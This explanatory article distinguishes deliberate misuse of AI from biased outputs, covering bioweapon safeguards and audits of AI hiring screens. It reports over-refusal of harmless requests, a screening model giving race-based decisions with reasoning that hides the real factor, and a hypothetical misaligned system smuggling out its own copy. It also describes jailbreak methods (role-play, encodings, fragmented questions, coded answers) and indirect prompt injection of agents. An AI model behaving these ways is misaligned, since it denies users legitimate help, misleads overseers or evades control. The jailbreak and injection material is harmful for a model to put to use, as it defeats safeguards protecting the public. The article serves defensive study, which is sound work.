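# Misuse and Abuse of AI Systems: Why Harmful Requests and Biased Outputs Call for Different Responses

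## What misuse and abuse mean for AI systems

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can harm people in two ways. A user may deliberately use the system to hurt someone, or the system may produce a biased or false output that hurts someone without anyone intending it. Writers on AI have used "misuse" for both, and "abuse" for several other things, which makes it hard to tell which problem a proposed remedy is meant to address.

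Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write text messages that appear to come from a bank and persuade pensioners to move their savings. Now suppose an employer asks a language model (an AI that reads and writes text) to score two hundred CVs out of ten. Two applicants have the same degree and experience, and their CVs are worded almost identically, but one gets an eight and the other a six. The only real difference is that the lower-scoring applicant has a name common in an ethnic minority.

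The fraudster intended harm, whereas the employer wanted to save time and the developer, the company that built the model, wanted the scores to be useful. The developer can make the fraud harder by making the model refuse the request. Refusal doesn't help the applicant, because asking a model to score CVs is a legitimate request. Somebody has to discover that the scores are skewed, which takes many comparisons because no single score looks wrong. The developer can make these comparisons, and so can the deployer, the organisation that uses the model (here the employer). The applicant bears the loss but can't make them, because he or she sees neither the model nor the other scores.

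In the fraudster's case, misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. The applicant has suffered an output harm, which is unintended harm from a model's own biased or false output.

### How developers restrain a model, and how bias gets in

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. It can then continue almost any text, including vile text. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference work on attacks, describes a typical sequence. First, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Next, people compare alternative answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer.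 Finally, the developer adjusts the main model so that its answers score well with the second model.

Post-training can teach a model refusal, which means declining requests that it classifies as harmful to answer. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. Abstention can look much the same to the user, but the model declines because it lacks the information to answer.

Developers often add a classifier, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not. Classifiers have their own weaknesses, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a classifier may fail in the same cases as the model it protects.

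A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The user tells the model to begin with an enthusiastic yes, or to play a character who ignores the rules, and the model follows that instruction instead of refusing. Others put the request in a form that safety training didn't cover but the model can still interpret, such as an encoding or a less common language. In both cases, the user can read a refusal and try again.

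A model can become biased without anyone attacking it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by about a hundred experts, traces bias to almost every stage of development. Data collectors may leave out whole languages or groups, and labelers may mark the speech of poorer people as unprofessional. Models trained on hiring records learn the old preferences in them, and tests built around the United States can miss faults that appear elsewhere. Developers can rebalance the data before training, change the training itself, or correct the outputs afterwards, and many do all three because none is reliable. Some remedies can also add biases, including training on human feedback, which is used to teach models to refuse requests and whose effect on bias depends on who gives the feedback.

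There is also no agreed finishing line. The *International AI Safety Report* finds it unclear how to separate data that reflect a real difference between groups, such as how common a disease is, from data that perpetuate a prejudice. Some mathematical results suggest that a system may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once, though other researchers hold that developers can meet several of them together to a large extent. So a developer who tackles bias has no opponent, but may not know when the job is done. (Measuring dangerous capabilities has similar gaps, so this is a difference of degree.)

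Biased outputs hurt people in two ways. Allocational harm occurs when a biased system gives some groups fewer jobs, loans or other goods. Models that screen CVs, for example, have often favoured White women's names over Black women's. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or omits a group. Image generators mostly draw adults between 18 and 40 when the user gives no age, and they show older people in a narrow set of roles. Often no one person is in a position to complain about representational harm, because it affects a whole group instead of depriving a particular person of something countable, such as a job or loan.

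### Conflicting meanings of the two words

Researchers on automation used both words decades before chatbots, and neither word implied malicious intent. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines misuse as over-reliance, where operators trust a machine so much that they fail to monitor it properly or make skewed decisions. Abuse occurs when designers automate a task and managers install the result without due regard for how it affects human performance, leaving operators with whatever work the automation doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse.

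In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the recruiter who accepts the scores of eight and six without checking them is misusing the scoring tool, and the managers who installed it and left her a few seconds per candidate have committed abuse. The fraudster has done neither. These terms therefore cover much of what goes wrong around an output harm, but almost nothing that most AI researchers now call misuse.

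Software security engineers use both "misuse" and "abuse" for hostile acts. They write short scenarios of what an attacker might do with a system, called "misuse cases" or "abuse cases", and many treat the two names as interchangeable.

NIST has switched from "abuse" to "misuse". The earlier edition of its reference work (NIST, 2024) listed four goals for an attacker on generative AI: disrupting the system's availability, corrupting its outputs, breaching privacy, and "abuse". An abuse violation occurred when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives", and the examples included hate speech, media that incite violence and malicious code. The March 2025 edition calls the fourth goal "misuse enablement", though it keeps "abuse" among its keywords, and NIST's announcement of that edition uses the term "misuse attacks".

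NIST replaced the word and also changed the definition. The 2024 definition depended on the attacker's purpose. In the 2025 version, by Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker tries to get around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Somebody who writes malware with a model that has no restrictions therefore fits the old definition but not the new one.

The editions also differ on indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email for a model to read. The 2024 text listed abuse as a possible result. The 2025 text lists only harms to availability, integrity and privacy, and adds that the victim is often the user. Anyone who cites NIST for a definition of misuse therefore has to give the year. Neither "misuse" nor "abuse" covers the job applicant's case, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that arise without an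 attacker, such as inaccuracy.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) seeks a clear boundary between safety, meaning protection from unintended harm, and security, meaning protection from deliberate attack, but it uses "misuse" in both categories. Under safety, misuse occurs when a user relies on wrong medical advice that a model gave because of gaps in its training data. Under security, it occurs when an attacker manipulates a model into writing malicious code.

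Their case for the boundary is better than their use of the word. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob computes it again from what he received, and if the two don't match, he knows that noise has garbled the text. Now suppose Eve intercepts the message and wants to change it. The checksum is useless against her, because she can alter *m* and attach the correct checksum for the altered version. Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot produce a code that matches her forgery. The wrong message arrives in both cases, but Alice needs a different remedy when someone changes it on purpose.

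AI differs from the security example in one respect. An authentication code also detects errors caused by noise, so Alice could use it for both problems, but a model that refuses every fraudster may still score the applicant unfairly low.

In *Two different meanings of "misuse"*, Shlegeris further divides hostile misuse into two kinds. In the first, weak actors gain the power to do harm they couldn't do before, such as designing a biological weapon. In the second, people who are already powerful use AI to entrench themselves, with totalitarian rule as the worst outcome. Refusal training can help against weak actors, such as a would-be poisoner, but it does little against powerful ones, because the system's legitimate owners have often authorised what they do. For that kind of misuse, Shlegeris looks to transparency and robust governance. He also objects that people cite the graver danger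 from powerful actors while working on technical fixes for misuse by weak ones.

The objection applies to the definition of misuse given earlier. Harm "against the developer's wishes" covers the fraudster and the poisoner, but not a developer who uses its own model to do harm, or a government that does so with the developer's agreement.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

One way to avoid the dispute over terms is to group the routes to harm by what would prevent them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, does this, mainly according to which actor, if any, has bad intent. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

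| Area | What happens | What drives the risk | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker attacks critical infrastructure | The user is an adversary | Refusal training, monitoring, limits on access, protection against theft of the model |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as when it gives convincing answers that it "knows" are wrong | The AI is an adversary | Better oversight during training; security measures that treat the model as an untrusted insider |
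| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when it overloads a power line that needs maintenance | The real world is complex | Testing, more capable models, staged release, automatic checks on actions, keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and the like | New norms and institutions |

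Testing for misuse has to account for an adversary. The developer first tests whether the model is capable of the harm, and adds safeguards if it is. Testers then try to break the safeguards. Shah and colleagues want these testers to have an unfair advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a hired tester. Mistakes don't call for this kind of testing, since no one is trying to cause them. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as it does on human ones.

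Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they consider them a much less likely source of severe harm than misuse or misalignment. That judgment does not apply to hiring, because by severe harm they mean harm to humanity as a whole. They concede that mistakes seldom meet this standard partly because it is so high. A skewed hiring score falls far short of it but can still keep someone from getting a job. The four risk areas apply better to hiring, since Shah and colleagues define them for harms from AI in general.

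The applicant's six would usually count as a mistake, because the model didn't know that the number it produced would cause harm. But Shah and colleagues use what they call a "very expansive notion" of knowing. It covers a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias and one that training has taught to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. The model need not hide anything. On this reading, a model that has learned a consistent preference for certain names may be misaligned, even though it has no plan or ill will.

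The right response depends on how regular the error is. Testing and checking are the natural response to a slip, such as the model giving an applicant a six because it misread a date. But if every applicant with a certain kind of name loses two points, the model learned that bias in training, and the developer has to find out what caused it and train the model differently. The *International AI Safety Report* defines misalignment even more broadly, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with the intentions or values of developers, users or society. This definition doesn't mention knowledge, so the biased scorer is misaligned almost by definition.

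Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In such cases they advise using the remedies from each area involved, but they leave open whether some combinations need their own remedies.

### The International AI Safety Report's three categories

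Governments are more likely to encounter the scheme in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which divides risks into misuse, also called malicious use; malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society and the economy. The report is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and drew on more than a hundred experts, including nominees from over thirty countries and international organisations.

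Its definition of misuse is close to DeepMind's but wider, because it requires only that somebody deliberately uses AI to cause harm, whether or not the developer objects. Shlegeris's powerful actors therefore qualify. Its malfunctions category combines unreliable outputs, which DeepMind would mostly class as mistakes, with loss of control, which DeepMind would mostly class as misalignment. Over-reliance, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, appears under systemic risks as "automation bias".

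The *International AI Safety Report* has treated bias less consistently. The 2025 edition classed it as a malfunction, alongside reliability problems and loss of control, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote lists bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts among the subjects it no longer addresses. Bias still appears in a table of reliability failures, which gives "inaccurate and biased medical information" as an example of hallucination, the usual word for a model's fabrications. The 2026 edition refers readers to other assessments that cover fairness and human rights, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. Still, a minister who read only this edition would learn a great deal about fraud but almost nothing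 about bias against job applicants.

The 2026 edition acknowledges that these categories overlap too. Its chapter on malicious use covers companion chatbots that developers have tuned to hold users' attention and that can foster psychological dependence, even if nobody intended harm. Its chapter on malfunctions has a box on attackers who deliberately make systems fail, for example by hiding instructions in a website that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) will visit. The agent then works against its user, who has asked for nothing wrong.

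## Refusing requests for help with biological weapons

A user who asks a chatbot how to make and spread a dangerous pathogen is clearly misusing it. One successful attack could kill a great many people, so developers use several safeguards. They test whether the model could help, train it to refuse, run classifiers on requests and answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and limit some versions of their best models to vetted users.

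### Testing for dangerous capability

Developers first check whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. Shah and colleagues set a capability level at which misuse becomes plausible and translate it into a score on a set of test tasks. If the model scores below that threshold, the developer can argue that it is too weak to cause the harm. Otherwise, the developer has to make the harder argument that the safeguards will work. Testers attack the safeguards to measure how difficult it is to access the dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues concede that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to the overall risk.

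A model isn't dangerous just because it can give some facts about pathogens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets three conditions for giving a non-expert serious help. The answers have to be reliable, because a non-expert can't check them. They also have to be detailed and specific, and cover the great majority of the questions that come up in a long technical process. The paper therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work on nearly every question in a field and in effect remove the model's safeguards.

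Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give malicious users capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. The same capabilities are valuable to honest researchers, and harmful work can look like legitimate research. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Malicious users can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

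### What refusal training teaches a model

To train refusal, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model until it tends to produce them. A model trained on nothing else would soon refuse almost everything, so the developer mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers. The quantity that training reduces is roughly

*L* = *α* × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − *α*) × (error on harmless requests),

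where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get.

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless, and a model trained to refuse the request can learn to associate those words with refusal too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Training on this request can teach a model to refuse requests containing "can you help me" or "create a video". Xue and colleagues removed the harmful parts of training requests and tested a version of Llama 3 (an open model from Meta) on what remained. It refused about 4% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training and 71% afterwards, even though the training data included harmless examples. When they reworded the requests to resemble the originals less, refusals fell to 45%.

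Safety training also raised the refusal rate on a separate set of harmless requests from 5% to 57%, and on a set of school mathematics problems from zero to 96%. Xue and colleagues had used about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples in that training. When they replaced these with only 248 examples, each built from the harmless parts of a harmful request, the two rates fell to 21% and 1%. But the model then failed to refuse 8% of the requests in one harmful set, up from 1.4%.

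The wording of refusals in training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in a training set into a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and the reasons that follow it. A Llama model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. It answered 39% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, while the same model trained on the reasons alone answered 71%. When the reasons named the specific act the user asked about, the figure rose to 80%. Kim and Kim suggest that attaching a stock phrase to hundreds of different requests encourages the model to react to alarming words instead of meaning. Leaving the phrase out made little difference to safety on one set of harmful requests, but on another the model complied with 6% of requests instead of 2%.

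Both experiments used small open models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a commercial chatbot refuses. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Rates also differed according to which group of people a request mentioned. Across all 21 models, over-refusal had almost no correlation (−0.03) with unsafe answers to harmful prompts. Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest over-refusal rate and still produced unsafe answers to nearly 12% of harmful prompts, while one Qwen model from China stayed below 1% on both measures.

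A developer trying to reduce over-refusal in a particular model often does face a trade-off with safety, as Xue and colleagues did. But the comparison between models suggests that many of them refuse harmless requests without being any safer as a result.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

One reason may be that a model's internal signal for harmfulness is distinct from its signal for refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for both in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. They ran 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests through a model, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

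*v* = normalise(mean of harmful − mean of harmless).

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Chua and colleagues, following earlier researchers, measured it at the last token of the user's request, where it tracks whether the content is harmful, and at the end of the fixed text that separates the request from the answer, where it tracks whether the model is going to refuse. In earlier experiments, removing the direction measured at the second position stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, which showed that this direction controls behaviour.

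The directions for harm and refusal in a Llama model's activations are closely aligned in the middle layers but almost at right angles in the later layers. One signal can therefore be strong while the other is weak, so the model may not refuse exactly when its activations indicate harm. Chua and colleagues found the same overall structure in five families of models.

Jailbreaks exploited the gap in different ways. When an attacker asked the model to play a character without rules, the harmfulness signal stayed strong but the refusal signal dropped. Rewriting the request in innocent-looking language weakened the harmfulness signal instead, and disguising it as computer code weakened both signals. The harmfulness signal came back as the model wrote its answer, strongly for the first two attacks and more weakly for the third, but by then the model had already started to comply.

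Chua and colleagues then trained two models so that both signals would rise together on harmful requests, whether during the request or the answer. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell by more than three quarters, and over-refusal didn't increase. This is good evidence that the separation contributes to jailbreaks. The separation may also help explain over-refusal, if familiar phrases can set off the refusal signal when there is little sign of harm, though the jailbreak experiments don't show this directly.

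### Classifiers on requests and answers

Refusal training was a weak barrier in Anthropic's tests. Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of attack queries written by hired testers on several versions of Claude. A version without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This figure was probably low because the testers had often watered down their questions to get past the safeguards. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. It fell to 2% with a classifier checking the requests, and to 0.5% with another checking the answers.

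These classifiers are language models. Their training starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what is allowed and what isn't. For example, explaining school chemistry is allowed but scaling up the production of restricted chemicals isn't. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each item on the list. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreaks to them, so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised versions. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the list and generate new training data. The answer classifier reassesses the answer after every token, so it can cut it off partway through.

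To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that organises paid security testing. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When answers had to contain full detail, the most successful tester got only six across all their reports.

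However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version, this time for chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. So the system that people attacked for thousands of hours was not the one with the low false-alarm rate. The 2025 paper reported no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one.

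Further testing exposed two kinds of weakness in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through a longer, harmless text and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code, for example by giving chemicals the names of food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science under normal conditions, 49% under one of these attacks and 32% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive worse answers, though the wide gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that lowers accuracy less.

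Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, they added a small classifier that checked every exchange first and passed only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, a probe does the first check. It applies a simple formula to activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. It also makes different mistakes from an ordinary classifier, and the two work better together than either does alone.

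| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

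One attack got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, which is a serious weakness. The final system underwent about 1,700 hours of attacks, and Anthropic says it uses roughly 1% more computing.

The saving in compute is clear, but two of the other improvements are smaller than they look. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop didn't come from the new architecture. The final system had a single weakness found in 198,000 queries, so chance could easily account for its lead over the two before it. There is better evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps, because all three newer systems had lower rates of serious weaknesses than the old one.

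More capable models have brought back the problem of false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, including many ordinary questions about health, so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier. The system passed blocked requests to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, instead of refusing them. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there, which makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug development.

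A classifier also has to be switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Testing by outside attackers would not have revealed that gap, because they were attacking a system with the classifiers on.

### Rare attackers who keep trying

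When attacks are rare, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.4% of harmless exchanges can still block far more harmless exchanges than malicious ones. Suppose it screens 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are malicious. It stops 95 of the malicious exchanges and misses 5, but it also blocks about 4,000 harmless ones (0.4% of 999,900). Only about 2% of the roughly 4,095 exchanges it blocks are malicious.

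This happens because attackers are so rare. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would cut the number of harmless exchanges blocked to about 500, but still only about 16% of blocked exchanges would be malicious, and the classifier would still miss five attacks.

Those five misses matter more than the average suggests, because attackers don't send requests at random. They see what fails and try something else. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

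1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Real attempts aren't independent. Twenty versions of the same trick may all fail for the same reason, while someone who learns from each refusal may have a better than 64% chance of succeeding.

Building a weapon takes more than one answer. If an attacker needed ten separate answers and had a 64% chance of getting each one in 20 independent attempts, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that partial protection can greatly reduce the danger of a long process. They assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time, as their best tester did, and only partial information otherwise. They present the model as an illustration, since real steps aren't independent or equally hard.

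A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because a trick that works on one question will probably work on others. A developer who wants to stop misuse therefore has to ask what the best attacker can do, not the average one. When paid testers attacked the version with a small classifier in front of a large one, none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The paid testers' results alone would have made the system look safer than it was.

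An employer scoring CVs faces no adversary, so it is reasonable to measure the average gap between groups, and halving that gap does a lot of good. Halving the number of successful jailbreaks, however, may help very little if attackers can all switch to one that still works.

### Watching accounts and vetting users

Since most flagged exchanges are harmless, a developer can't reasonably ban someone for a single flag. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether false alarms are independent of each other. If they were, then at the 0.4% false-alarm rate from the example, only about one in 14,000 harmless users who sent 20 requests would collect three or more flags. But one user's false alarms often share a cause. A virologist's questions all look alarming for the same reason, so she could quickly collect three flags.

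In 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) adds that there were several such cases, and that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. Misuse, by definition, depends on what the user intends, but Anthropic had to act without knowing the scientists' intent. Its classifiers block certain kinds of content regardless of who asks for it, so they don't establish intent either.

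Vetting gives the developer better evidence of users' intent, because it finds out who they are before giving them access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one model offered in two forms. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations working in cybersecurity and the life sciences. By default, these organisations must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Vetting gives fewer potential attackers access and allows legitimate biologists to do work that a classifier would block. It doesn't help an honest researcher whose organisation hasn't been approved, and an approved organisation may still employ someone dangerous.

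### Removing the knowledge, or judging only the answer

Classifiers, account monitoring and vetting depend on the developer controlling the model. Anyone who downloads its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without these safeguards. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

Filtering training data should work best where dangerous work relies on specific facts that a model can't easily infer from the remaining data. But it withholds those facts from vaccine researchers as well as attackers, and vetting users later can't restore them. Shah and colleagues raise a similar concern about removing a capability after training. They would like to do it, but they say the technique has remained elusive and may damage too many beneficial uses.

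OpenAI introduced a different approach, called "safe-completions", with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that training a model to either comply or refuse works badly when the user's intent is unclear. The same question may come from a student or an attacker, and a general answer may be safe for both even if a detailed one wouldn't be. OpenAI therefore trains the model on the safety of its answer, with larger penalties for worse breaches of the safety rules. Among safe answers, it rewards the more helpful ones, and a refusal can earn some reward if it includes an explanation and suggests a safe alternative. Someone who asks how laboratories grow a virus for a vaccine might get an outline of the process without the instructions needed to carry it out.

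OpenAI reports that this approach made its models more helpful and safer than refusal training did on questions whose answers have both good and bad uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The lower severity matters for biological weapons because a vague answer is much less dangerous than a complete protocol.

Safe-completion training weakens one argument for treating misuse and output harm differently, because a developer that judges only the model's answer no longer needs to decide whether the user is malicious. The same training process could penalize both a dangerously wrong medical answer and an answer that would help a poisoner. Refusal, which seemed the typical response to misuse, becomes one of many possible answers.

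Intent still matters when the developer writes the rules. A detailed protocol for growing a virus is unsafe because of what a malicious reader might do with it, so the developer has to consider that reader when deciding how much detail to allow. Intent also matters in testing. An attacker can ask ten questions that each deserve a safe, general answer and try to combine the results, so somebody has to test the system by attacking it.

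Nor would judging answers one at a time help the job applicant, whose score looks wrong only in comparison with other people's.

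## Biased screening of job applicants

When an AI system gives job applicants biased ratings, the harm is in its output. The employer's request for ratings is ordinary, so safeguards that screen for harmful requests, such as those against biological weapons, don't detect the bias. Researchers have to find it by experiment.

### Paired audits

The main method for detecting biased screening comes from economists, who developed it to study human employers. In a paired audit, the researcher makes two copies of a CV that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Because the qualifications are the same, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the signal. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively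 Black names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US firms found a gap of roughly two percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put language models in the employer's place. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the US. Each model saw one application at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview. When both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair reveals nothing about bias, so the result depends on the pairs that split:

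gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*,

where *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, *c* is the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and *n* is the number of all pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The gap was therefore 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, even though the model treated both candidates alike in 94% of pairs. If the name made no difference, the split pairs should divide about evenly, like coin tosses, and 953 to 443 is much too lopsided for that.

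A name is an imperfect signal of race. It can also suggest income, education or citizenship, so a paired audit that changes only the name can't separate the effects of these traits from the effect of race.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic settings

Early audits of language models suggested an easy remedy for bias, because the gap between groups almost disappeared when the prompt told the model to ignore race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked in more realistic hiring conditions. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT-4o, two versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. They used real CVs from information technology, with names and pronouns that indicated whether each candidate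 was Black or White and male or female.

Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another also warned the model not to favour disadvantaged groups either. In the simple setting, where the prompt contained little besides the CV, the gaps were around two percentage points or less. For the realistic setting, Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

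With Meta's details in the prompt, the three commercial models recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same CV. The Mistral model's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap was 12 points averaged over the four instructions and 15 points with a single instruction. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White candidates or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

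It isn't clear why the instructions failed. The gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted all the language about diversity from the Meta careers page text, including "people from all backgrounds", which a model might have taken as a hint. Gaps also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir. Asking the commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before they answered removed the race gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also demanded only the top 10% of applicants.

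The acceptance rates suggest a partial explanation. In the simple setting, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so few were close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision. In the realistic setting, they accepted between 40% and 83%. Screening that accepts nearly everyone is poorly suited to detecting bias, and employers with many applicants per job don't screen that way.

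The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One of these CVs described a military IT specialist. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model called the government experience transferable and recommended an interview. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, the model cited his lack of experience at modern technology companies and rejected him. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

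### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Removing names from CVs isn't enough to prevent racial bias, because models can infer race from other details. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The open models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over candidates linked to Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges may also differ in prestige, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

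Their own remedy was to edit the model's activations. As in the search for a refusal direction, they subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. After some rescaling, this gave a vector *u* of length 1, the direction in which the activations differ by race. They also calculated *m*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. While the model reads a CV, the edit replaces each activation *v* with

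*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*.

The term *v*·*u* is the activation's position along the race direction. The formula moves that position to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged, so the two candidates no longer differ along this direction. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender, in every layer and at every token. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint was cruder and left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

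The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5 points. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using short artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs and on the college clues. This is fairly strong evidence that the models had been responding to race when they favoured Howard and Morehouse.

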